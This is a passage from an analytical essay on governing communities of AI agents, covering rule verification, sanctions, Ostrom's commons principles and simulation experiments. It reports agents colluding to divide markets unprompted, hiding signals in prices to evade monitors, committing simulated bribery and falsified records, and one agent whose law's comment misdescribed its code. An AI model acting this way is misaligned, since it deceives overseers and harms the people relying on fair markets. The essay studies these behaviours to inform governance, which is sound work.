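For an enforced rule, a designer can sometimes prove a property of the whole community without knowing anything about the agents. For example, a marketplace may have a rule that no agent can spend more than its owner has deposited. An owner deposits 100, and the agent spends 60 and then tries to buy something for 50. The software blocks the purchase because the balance would fall to −10. Every balance starts at zero or above, and the software allows only purchases that keep it there, so no balance can become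 negative. The proof holds for any number of agents, honest or dishonest, for as long as the marketplace runs. It assumes only that the code is correct and that all spending passes through it.

Premise 2 is therefore false for properties of this kind. But many rules a company would want are harder to enforce than a spending limit.

A rule that checks each action separately is easy to evade. If the software refuses any payment above 1,000, an agent can make eleven payments of 950. To catch this, the software has to check each action against the trace, the record of what the agent has done so far. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of such checks depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. For example, the software can't enforce a ban on trading between agents with the same owner if the trace doesn't record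 who owns each agent. In a community, the relevant history may also be spread over several agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that can consider events involving another agent when it decides whether to allow an agent's action.

Other rules give a checker nothing definite to look for. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes a checker for rules in ordinary language, which designers first break down into yes-or-no questions about the trace. It does not cover rules whose compliance cannot be judged from the trace. "Did the agent confirm the price before paying?" would be a suitable question, but "Did the agent bargain in good faith?" probably wouldn't be, unless somebody first defined which actions in the trace count as bad faith.

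Formal proof also requires translating the rule into a formal language, and this step often goes wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A valid proof that the company's code satisfies a mistranslated rule would not show that the code satisfies the intended one.

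Correctly blocking a forbidden action guarantees only compliance with the rule, and the results can still be bad. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handled transactions with software tools. Blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 percent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated this study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest grade of certainty, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The explanation is still believable, because blocking one route doesn't change what the agent is trying to do.

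A proof about a rule must cover every state in which the rule might run, while a trial run covers only the present one. GovSim-SelfGovern runs each proposed law on a copy of the current game before the agents vote. It rejects laws that create resources out of nothing or that set an agent's catch limit too low for it to survive. Some consequences of these checks can be worked out beforehand. For five agents without savings, the limits must add up to at least 35, so in a lake with a capacity of 56 no acceptable law can hold the permitted catch to 28 while all five stay in the game. But the trial run can miss what a law does later. If a law removes an agent once the stock falls below 40, and the stock is now 70, the trial run shows no removal.

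### The governance graph

Blocking is too blunt for many violations, and software can attach a consequence to an act instead. Pierucci and colleagues propose a structure for doing this, the governance graph, in the theoretical companion to their market experiments, also titled *Institutional AI*. It works from outside the agents, so it doesn't matter which models they run on. The structure has these parts:

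- **The graph** is a map of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, with arrows for the permitted moves between them. Each standing determines which actions remain open to the agent. Each arrow has a trigger and a cooldown, which is the time before the same move can happen to the same agent again.
- **The manifest** is a public, machine-readable statement of the rules. It uses a version of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, so each rule specifies who must or must not do what, under which conditions, and what happens otherwise.
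- **The Governance Engine** applies the rules. One component, the Oracle, compares public records of actions and messages with the manifest, and another, the Controller, imposes the sanctions.

The smallest version has two standings, active and suspended. An agent that commits a violation is suspended for a fixed time and then returns. This version has about three settings to choose, but it treats a small pricing anomaly the same as systematic manipulation, and an aggressive agent may decide that violations are worth an occasional suspension. A version with three standings adds a warning and has about nine settings. A version with four standings adds fines and separate ways back from each penalty, and has at least eighteen settings.

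A designer can prove simple facts about such a graph by following the arrows. In the three-standing version, for example, an agent that starts out active needs two separate violations before it is suspended. The designer can also find mistakes this way. Suppose that in the two-standing version a suspension lasts 6 rounds and the cooldown, counted from the same moment, lasts 10. An agent that returns after its suspension can break the rules for 4 rounds without being suspended again.

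Pierucci and colleagues also prove that if the sanction for departing from the intended behaviour is larger than any agent's gain from departing, no agent profits from departing alone. For example, a seller that makes an extra 30 by cheating and is fined 40 ends up 10 worse off than if it had complied.

This calculation assumes that every cheat is fined. If the Oracle catches only half of them, the average fine per cheat is 20 and cheating is profitable, so the company would have to set the fine above 60. The result also covers only agents that break the rules alone. If two sellers break the pricing rule together and gain 50 each, a fine of 40 leaves each of them 10 ahead, although it would have stopped either from acting alone. The second-price auction has the same gap, and it matters here because *Institutional AI* cites experiments in which language-model agents divided up markets without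 instructions to collude. Finally, the result shows that the intended behaviour is stable once all agents have adopted it, but not that they will adopt it or that no worse pattern is also stable.

### Where proof stops

A proof holds for the agents and actions as the designer modelled them. The proofs about robots assume that every robot obeys, the auction proof assumes that bidders make no side deals, and the fishery proof assumes that the fish double each round. The company running the marketplace can route all payments through its own software, so that the proof about balances applies to the real system. Ghoroghi, who wants a computer model of a building to block unsafe commands to its equipment, warns that even this kind of checker can fail because sensors drift and models contain errors. The company can test its payment software for such faults before the marketplace opens, but it has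 no similar way to ensure that two agents with different owners never strike a deal.

Premise 2 therefore holds only in a narrower form. A designer can often derive what a community cannot do, and sometimes what would be best for a single agent, but not which of the many remaining actions agents will choose.

Agents that communicate in language widen this gap, because a designer can't list everything they might do with a message. Pierucci and colleagues cite research on hidden messages between agents, and warn that price patterns, timing and product descriptions could all carry them. In the model of the second-price auction, a bid is only an offer to pay, but a bid of 80.07 could also signal to another agent to stay out of the next auction. The company could close that channel by accepting only whole numbers, but nothing in the auction proof would have led it to look for the channel.

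## What long-lived human institutions can lend

For questions that proof can't settle, a designer can look at what human communities have done under their own rules. Villages have shared canals, fishing grounds and pastures under such rules, in some cases for centuries, so the rules have already had the long-term test that the marketplace company can't run. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that this record doesn't carry over to AI agents.

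### Ostrom's eight principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests, where it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that users couldn't organise themselves to manage these resources, and recommended government or private ownership. Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University built a database of case studies to find out which rules kept shared resources productive. The long-surviving systems seemed to share some general features but not specific rules, according to *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010). Ostrom therefore proposed eight general "design principles" in *Governing the Commons* (1990). According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán,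 2026), lasting institutions tend to follow these principles and failed ones tend to violate them.

Cox and colleagues checked the principles against 91 studies that appeared after Ostrom's book. They took 77 cases from the detailed studies. Where the text allowed, they recorded which principles were present in each case and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all.

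| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. The resource has clear limits | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules on use fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Users' benefits are proportional to their contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
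| 4a. Monitors watch the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Sanctions are graduated, depending on the seriousness and context of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users have quick, cheap local ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
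| 8. Larger systems organise these tasks in nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common with each of the eleven features than without it. The difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level for ten of them and at the 10 percent level for nested layers. But none of the features guaranteed success. Seven of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions failed, for example, and Cox and colleagues recommend reading the principles as probabilistic. The data also have gaps, because many case studies didn't discuss every principle. Only 22 cases had data on benefits and contributions.

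### Whether the principles explain the successes

Ostrom drew up the principles after she knew which communities had lasted, and anyone who compares enough features of a few survivors will find some that they share by accident. But the principles kept predicting success in later studies, which accidental features shouldn't do. Researchers probably didn't find the principles only because they were looking for them, since 31 of the 91 studies never mentioned them, and the evidence from those 31 was at least as favourable as the evidence from the rest.

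Survivors are also easier to study, since a community that collapsed after three years may have left no records. This would inflate the success rates in the table, but it wouldn't by itself create a gap between the two columns. Suppose 100 communities have graduated sanctions and 100 don't, and 40 in each group survive, so the sanctions make no difference. If researchers find every survivor but only a quarter of the failures, they will see 40 successes and 15 failures in each group, a success rate of 73 percent in both.

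Hindsight could create a gap, though. In Maharashtra, India, Ghate and Nagendra compared three forest communities that all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. A researcher who knows how each community fared may be more likely to judge the successful one's sanctions to be real. Cox and colleagues followed the original researchers' judgements on such points, so their table would include any hindsight in those judgements.

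Causation can also run the other way. When Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India, they found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards after a forest has already deteriorated. The principles and the successes may also have a common cause. Singleton and Taylor argue that the people in Ostrom's successful communities were vulnerable to one another, and that this enabled the communities to fulfil the principles and to last. If they are right, the company could install every principle and still lack what made those communities succeed, because sellers' agents with different owners may not depend on each other.

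### From a principle to a rule

Even if the principles do explain the successes, most of the work of writing the rules remains. The principle of graduated sanctions doesn't specify how large the first fine should be or how many offences should lead to expulsion. A marketplace that expels a seller for its third offence and one that waits for the fiftieth could both claim to follow it.

Such details can matter a lot. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) gives the example of rice farmers in Bali. They have a reason to plant at different times, because water is scarce, but also a reason to plant together, because shared fallow periods keep pests down. Yields were highest when water temples coordinated planting on a scale between the single farming group and the whole catchment. Farmers following the principle of nested layers would have known to organise on several scales,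 but not which scale to use for setting planting dates.

The company can't solve this problem by copying a successful community's rules, because the second principle is that rules must fit local conditions. The municipality of Dhulikhel, Nepal, banned all harvesting of forest products, although villagers had customarily collected leaf litter and fallen twigs. Compliance was very low, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

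A marketplace also isn't clearly a commons. Some of the things its agents share do resemble one, such as buyers' trust in the ratings, which every fake review reduces. Prices are different, because the principles that sustain cooperation in a group could also sustain a cartel. Sellers who agree to keep prices high have to stop each other from charging less, and clear membership, mutual monitoring and graduated penalties would help them do it.

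### When a result carries over

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in medicine and social policy. Nancy Cartwright argues that a measure that worked in one place will work in another only if it can play the same causal role there and the supporting conditions are also present. Daniel Steel points out that comparing the two places can be circular, because if we had to know how the second place behaves before we could call them similar, we wouldn't need the evidence from the first. He proposes tracing the steps by which the measure worked and comparing the places only at the steps where they are likely to differ.

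Gautam and Shivakoti's study of two Nepalese forests, both with paid guards, illustrates how a supporting condition can matter. In Jylachitti, households paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid them, users didn't supervise them, and overextraction was becoming a problem by the end of the study. An unpopular harvesting ban probably contributed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the guards were managed, but it suggests that guards work better when they answer to the people who depend on the forest.

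**Graduated sanctions** start mild, so that a member who makes an honest mistake can stay, and get harsher for a member who keeps offending. The community therefore has to recognise when the same member offends again. Suppose a seller gains 30 each time it cheats, the fine is 10 for a first offence and 50 for a second, and the company detects every offence. A seller with one lasting account gains 20 the first time and loses 20 the second, so it has a reason to stop. A seller that can open a new account for 1 after each offence gains 19 every time.

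The company could prevent this by taking a deposit of 40 for each account and returning it only after six months without an offence. A seller that cheated once and abandoned its account would then lose the deposit as well as the fine, and end up 20 worse off.

The penalty also has to reach somebody who can change the agent's behaviour. A fisher who loses a week's catch remembers it, but an agent that its operator resets after each task keeps no record of its last fine. The fine works only if the owner notices it and changes the agent's instructions or replaces the agent. An owner can correct fifty copies of an agent at once, but copying can also spread bad behaviour. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025), a theoretical proposal to apply Ostrom's principles to organisations that use AI agents, treats these agents as replicating and subject to selection for profit. If a trick earns more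 than the fines for it, owners have a reason to copy the agents that use it.

Expulsion, the last step on the scale, deters only members who would lose something by leaving. Cox and colleagues cite evidence that communities manage a resource better when they depend on it, and that links to outside markets can weaken arrangements that used to work. An owner who can move an expelled agent to a rival marketplace in minutes loses little, unless the agent leaves behind a deposit or a reputation that took time to earn.

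**Monitoring** is in some ways easier among agents. In a Peruvian irrigation system that Trawick studied, farmers watered one section of land at a time, so everybody could see who was taking water and monitoring took little effort. Marketplace software can likewise log every payment and message. But agents can act too fast for people to check everything. If a thousand agents each take one action a minute, they take 1.44 million actions a day. A person who checks one a minute for eight hours gets through 480, so checking them all would take 3,000 people. Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring, and it can check only what the logs record.

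Accountability of monitors was the best-supported feature in the review, but how to make a software monitor accountable is less clear. A guard paid by households has a reason to work hard because they can dismiss him. A monitoring agent has no wage to lose, but users could still inspect its decisions and vote to replace it. Replacing poor monitors would leave better ones in place, even if none of them feared dismissal. If the company alone appoints the monitor, the arrangement is closer to Dhulikhel's than to Jylachitti's.

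**Clear boundaries** require a community to know who its members are. Software can check an account's credentials more reliably than villagers can patrol a bay, but one member can hold several accounts. Suppose ten owners have one account each, and the marketplace divides 100 units of computing capacity equally among accounts, so each owner gets 10. If one owner opens ten more accounts, it holds 11 of the 20 and gets 55 units, while every other owner gets 5. The boundary has kept outsiders out but has not protected the other owners' shares. To prevent this, the company would have to divide the capacity among owners, which requires a way to identify them.

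All three mechanisms also work better when harm is slow. A person with one boat can catch only so many fish before the neighbours notice, but an agent might break a rule a thousand times before anyone sanctions it. The company can slow agents down with a rate limit, such as ten sales a day for a new account.

Premise 3 is therefore too sweeping. The company can draw on the human record for mechanisms to consider and conditions to check, and software can sometimes substitute for a condition that agents lack. But the communities in the review had no members who could be in fifty places at once, so the company can't use their success rates to estimate how often a system of deposits, rate limits and graduated fines would succeed among agents.

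### The principles as software

Researchers tried Ostrom's principles on software agents long before anyone built agents on language models. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) wrote six of the eight principles in the Event Calculus, a logical language for describing how events change what is true. Under one axiom, for example, an agent's count of offences falls by one when the head of the institution upholds its appeal. They left out the right to organise and nested layers, which involve more than one institution. For the experiments, they rewrote the axioms as C++ functions.

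Pitt and colleagues simulated an institution with 100 members and 20 outsiders, who drew on a pool of up to 10,000 units. The pool refilled at a rate that changed every 50 steps. Under graduated sanctions, a first offence barred a member from requesting resources for five steps, a second for ten and a third for fifteen. A further offence led to expulsion. They ran each version 100 times, for up to 500 steps per run.

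When all members obeyed the rules, the pool with boundaries alone ran out after about 140 steps in every run. With rules for allocating resources as well, a fifth of the institutions lasted more than twice as long. When members could also vote on the method of allocation, all 100 institutions lasted to the end. Without the vote, an outside authority chose the method every 50 steps, which was too slow when the refill rate changed.

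Pitt and colleagues then made half the members willing to take up to 20 percent more than their allocation, and added accidental errors. Four-fifths of the institutions with only the first three principles now ran out of resources before step 140. Institutions that also monitored members and expelled them for a first offence rarely ran out, but they expelled far more than 50 of their members, including many who had made mistakes. Graduated sanctions kept many more members in, and no institution ran out. Appeals kept even more in, but a few institutions ran out early because deliberate offences were sometimes treated as accidents.

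The amount of monitoring mattered as much as its presence. The next table covers runs without accidental errors, graduated sanctions or appeals.

| Members | Share of members checked per step | Pools that ran out | Total use, in thousands of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obey | none | none | 1,987 |
| All obey | 1% | very few | 1,829 |
| All obey | 10% | all, before step 150 | 405 |
| Half take too much | none | all, before step 160 | 606 |
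| Half take too much | 1% | all, most before step 175 | 734 |
| Half take too much | 10% | 30%, before step 175 | 1,306 |

Each check removed 50 units from the pool, so checking 10 percent of 100 members used 500 units a step, about an eighth of the roughly 4,000 that members could have taken at most. Checking at this rate saved most of the institutions with many cheats but ruined every institution without any. A company that knew only that monitoring is a good principle could have chosen either level.

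Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions, but their results support a weaker claim. Obedient members didn't need monitoring, and a few institutions failed with all six principles in place. The simulation also guaranteed conditions that may not hold for real agents. An expelled agent could never rejoin, the monitor never made a false report, and an agent that had served its penalty could decide to behave better. The experiment shows that the mechanisms don't require human members, but not how agents would respond to a sanction if nobody had programmed the response. This is one reason researchers have since run fishery experiments with language models.

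### Constitutions that nobody tried first

The rules of a commons often develop over generations, but the company has to adopt its rules all at once. Written national constitutions are a closer precedent in this respect, because countries adopt them without a trial. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

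Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. About 7 percent lasted less than two years, half had ended by age 18, and 19 percent reached 50. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, puts the halfway point at 19 years. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) cites a paper by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of 900 constitutions had reached 100 years.

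These figures measure the survival of documents. A constitution "dies" when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. The Dominican Republic has adopted 29 constitutions since 1844, yet its regime stayed authoritarian through the changes. Chile's 1980 constitution, which Pinochet commissioned, outlived his dictatorship, with significant amendments. A long life therefore doesn't show that a constitution served its people well. Replacements also often keep part of the earlier content, so a constitution's early death doesn't show that all its rules failed.

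The risk of death also changes with age. The 2007 paper shows peaks at around ten and thirty-five years. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a post by one of the researchers, quotes a different estimate from the book. There the risk peaks once, at about 27 deaths per 1,000 at age fifteen, and falls to 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. These rates look too low, because if no more than 27 in 1,000 died each year, at least 59 percent would reach age nineteen. In both estimates, however, the risk peaks a decade or more after adoption, so a constitution that has survived its first few years may still have its most dangerous period ahead.

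How long a constitution lasts depends partly on its design. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. The way survival is counted may explain part of this gap. South Korea has thoroughly revised its constitution several times through amendment, and each revision counts as survival, although replacing the constitution with one that differed just as much would have counted as its end. Elkins and colleagues also expected short constitutions to last longer, because they contain fewer specific commitments that could become outdated, but longer ones were slightly more durable. A short rule set may be easier to check, but these findings give no reason to think it will last longer.

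The mechanism again determines whether the finding about amendment carries over to the marketplace. Elkins and colleagues think that constitutions die mainly because a president or other executive finds their limits too burdensome and breaks them. Easy amendment gives the executive a lawful alternative. In the marketplace, the company is in the executive's position, because it controls the software and may come to find its own rules inconvenient. If it can amend them easily, the rule set may last longer, but sellers may lose protections they relied on when they joined.

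The constitutional record suggests that something can be known about a rule set in advance. A constitution's amendment procedure is in the text on the day of adoption, and it helps predict whether the constitution will still be in force fifty years later. The record doesn't show that adopting untested rules is safe, since half of these constitutions were gone within two decades. Elkins and colleagues could discover the link between amendment procedures and survival only because they had hundreds of earlier constitutions to compare, and agent communities have no such collection.

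## What experiments on simulated communities have found

No country can repeat the same fifty years under a different constitution, so nobody can say for certain how much of a constitution's success or failure was due to its text. In a simulation, a researcher can start identical agents with identical resources under two rule sets, run each version as many times as the budget allows, and compare the results. Premise 4 of the sceptical argument is that such trials don't reveal how a community behaves in the long run. The experiments that vary the rules have all been short, but they can at least show whether a change of rules affects the outcome, and whether the effect is the same in every community.

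### One lake and fifteen models

Rehm's fishery extends GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In GovSim, five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river for up to 12 months. Each month the agents privately decide how much to take, learn what the others took, and talk. What remains regrows as in Rehm's lake, but a resource that falls below 5 units never recovers. The agents have no laws or penalties and can influence each other only by persuasion.

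Piatti and colleagues ran fifteen language models of the time through each of the three versions five times. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 8 of 15 runs, while several smaller models used it up in the first month. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit. The resource then survived in only 5 of 15 runs. The drop from eight to five could be due to chance, but the agents' catches also became much less equal.

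The rules of the game were the same in all these runs, so GovSim tested models. Later researchers used simulations to test rules.

### A ban with and without fines

*Institutional AI* does this with a market of two products and two firms, each run by an agent. In each round, each agent decides how much of each product its firm will make, up to 100 units in total, and the price of a product falls as total output rises. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits, and keep notes.

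Each firm can make one of the two products at a lower cost than its rival can, so the firms can collude without communicating if each makes only that product. An earlier experiment, which this one reproduces, set each product's price at 100 minus half of that product's total output, with unit costs of 40 for a firm's cheaper product and 50 for the other. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell at about 63, and each firm earns about 1,440 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Either firm could earn another 200 in a single round by also selling 20 units of its rival's product, so the arrangement lasts only if both refrain.

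The experiment has three regimes. In the first, the firms have no rules against collusion. The second uses a declared rule, a short constitution in each agent's prompt that forbids coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply, and warns that someone may be monitoring the agent's decisions. In the third, software applies the governance graph described earlier, checking for signs of collusion and responding with warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and suspension as a last resort.

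Each regime ran 15 times with each of six line-ups, for 270 runs in all. The outcome is a score from 0 to 4, based on how much the firms specialise and how much of each product one firm controls, compared with what competition would produce. The complete division in the example above would score 4.

| Models running the two firms | No rules | Declared ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast (both) | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
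| GPT-5 Mini (both) | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (both) | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The declared ban made almost no difference on average. The score rose with GPT-5 Mini, but that could be chance, given 15 runs and a typical spread of about one point between them. Enforced sanctions lowered the score in every line-up, and the worst line-up under sanctions did better than the best line-up under either of the other regimes. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

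This gives the marketplace company a reason to doubt any rule against collusion that exists only in the agents' instructions. But we should be cautious about the size of the improvement, because the software punishes specialisation and concentration, the same two things the score measures. Each round, it also sends every firm a notice with the advice to "diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would lower the score whether or not buyers paid less. Profits did fall by about 16 percent, but the fines came out of profits, so we can't tell from the fall how much of that money reached buyers.

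The comparison between the ban and the sanctions isn't entirely even, either. Firms under sanctions received feedback about their standing every round, so some of the effect may come from the notices rather than the money. The designers also tested several versions of the sanctions in this same market before choosing one, whereas the ban had only one version. They collected new runs after making that choice, which guards against having picked a version that did well by chance, but the sanctions may still work only in this market.

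### Five ways to trade the same goods

A market's rules also determine how buyers and sellers meet, and the company has to choose some procedure even if nobody cheats. Chupilkin (2026) compared five procedures in *Artificial Institutions*. Each market has four buyers, who value an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent can trade once per period and is given only its own value or cost and the public history.

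The best possible result is three trades. If the three keenest buyers trade with the three cheapest sellers, the total gain is (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65), or 120. The fourth buyer values the item at 50 and the fourth seller's cost is 85, so a trade between them would lose 35. Chupilkin measured how much of the 120 the agents achieved under each of these rules:

- **Call market:** everyone submits a sealed bid or asking price. Software then matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
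- **Posted offers:** sellers post prices, and buyers simultaneously choose one or pass.
- **Posted bids:** the same with the roles reversed.
- **Continuous double auction:** agents arrive in random order, and each can accept the best standing offer, post its own, or pass.
- **Bilateral bargaining:** software pairs buyers and sellers at random. Each side makes one proposal, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

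He ran ten markets of five periods for each combination of rule and model, with everything else fixed. The table gives the percentage of the possible gain that the agents achieved.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
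| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The rules also fail in different ways. With posted offers, two buyers who pick the same seller can't both trade, and the markets averaged only 1.5 trades per period instead of three. In bargaining, trades happen at sensible prices, but a randomly matched pair may have no price that suits both. For example, the buyer who values the item at 70 can't trade with the seller whose cost is 85. A company that checked only whether prices looked reasonable would have rated bargaining highly.

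Whichever side posted prices first tended to make offers so attractive that it gave away most of the gains. Under posted offers, where sellers set the prices, buyers ended up with 83.7 percent of the gains. Under posted bids, where buyers set the prices, buyers kept only 14.3 percent. The company could not have predicted this by assuming that agents use whatever bargaining power the rules give them, which matters if it cares about a fair split.

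### Governments made of agents

Both of these experiments used small groups making simple choices. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated whole governments, in which agents play institutions such as a treasury, a central bank or a parliament. Of their three templates, the "communist" one concentrates power in an executive and a central planner, the "socialist" one has an elected parliament and several bodies that share oversight, and the "federal" one has separate branches on the American model. The labels are loose, and the templates don't represent real countries. They saw broadly similar misconduct when they removed the labels in extra runs with GPT-5 mini.

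The experiment covered six models, with 8 to 12 runs per combination. Another language model read the transcripts in segments and looked for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment contained a sufficiently serious abuse.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
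| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed least often under the socialist template. GPT-5 mini failed most often under the communist template and Claude under the federal one, though there were too few runs to settle which was worst. Two of the Qwen models failed in every run under all three templates.

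Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the governance structure drives corruption more strongly than the choice of model, unless the model is "saturated", meaning that it fails under almost any structure. This conclusion depends heavily on which models one counts. The figures for GPT-5 mini and Claude support it. Averaged over these two models, the failure rate ranges from 20 to 77.5 percent across governance templates, while the two models' own averages are only 21 points apart. But over all six models, the template averages differ by at most 21 points and the model averages by up to 57. Without the two Qwen models that failed every time, the gap is 31 points between templates and still larger, at 53 points, between models.

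They suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm the structure, since larger Qwen models failed more. That can't be the full explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed least of all, even though it is far more capable than a Qwen model with four billion parameters.

The templates also differ in their roles, economies and number of agents, not only in their rules. The federal government has 28 agents, the socialist one 23 and the communist one 21. Size could matter because a longer transcript has more chances to contain a bad segment, but it doesn't explain the results alone, since the smallest government had some of the highest failure rates. The company would learn from this experiment that the socialist template as a whole did better with two models, but not which of its features helped, and so not which rule to copy. The judging model is another source of error. On a sample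 of 200 segments, it missed about a quarter of those that human raters considered corrupt, and the raters disagreed with about a fifth of its findings of corruption.

### Communities that write their own laws

In these three experiments, a researcher chose the rules. Rehm instead tested whether a community does better when its members can make rules, a setup closer to a rule set with an amendment process. In his fishery, each agent could propose one law per round. A law could cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the game. If it won a majority, it took effect and ran again in every later round. In the comparison runs, the agents could talk but not make laws.

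He ran each version of the game 40 times, five times with each of eight models from four providers. In each run, a single model played all five agents. He counted a run as a success if the community reached round 12 and nobody starved.

| Game | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with plenty of fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress, with just enough fish | 5.0% | 5.0% |
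| Fatal, with too few fish for five agents | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the standard game is the most encouraging result, but it may be due to chance. Rehm matched each run with laws to one without laws that had the same model and random seed. In 12 of the 40 pairs, only the run with laws succeeded. In 3, only the run without laws did, and in the other 25, both runs had the same outcome. If laws made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5 percent of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look impressive by chance. Correcting for this raises the figure to 21 percent, so the experiment provides some evidence that self-government helped but doesn't establish it.

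In the duress game, arithmetic had already shown that some rule would let all five agents survive. The agents hardly ever followed such a rule, and all five survived in only 2 of 40 runs, with or without the power to make laws.

In the fatal game, a community without reserves can avoid starvation only by getting smaller. About a sixth of the 2,171 valid proposals that agents made across the three games would have immediately removed a named agent. Only 1.6 percent of these removal proposals passed, compared with 35 percent of proposals to cap catches.

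The single success with laws in the fatal game depends on the definition of success. One agent proposed a law that removed four of the five members, including itself, and the law passed by three votes to two. The last agent then had plenty of fish, and the run counts as a success because nobody had starved. A comment in the law described a fair lottery, but the code selected agents by how long they had been in the game.

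Rehm also tried three changes to the fatal game. He gave the agents more time to think before they propose and vote (extended reasoning). He let one agent, which he calls a dictator, enact laws without a vote. And he started the community with the treasury of 100 units mentioned earlier. The table shows the number of successes out of five for each model.

| Model | Standard, no laws | Standard, laws | Fatal, laws | Fatal, reasoning | Fatal, dictator | Fatal, treasury |
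|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Reasoning and the treasury each produced 11 successes in 40 runs. All 11 successes with reasoning came from removing members, whereas ten of the 11 communities that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members alive by sharing out the reserve. A company comparing only success rates would have considered the two changes equally good.

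### What the preview left out

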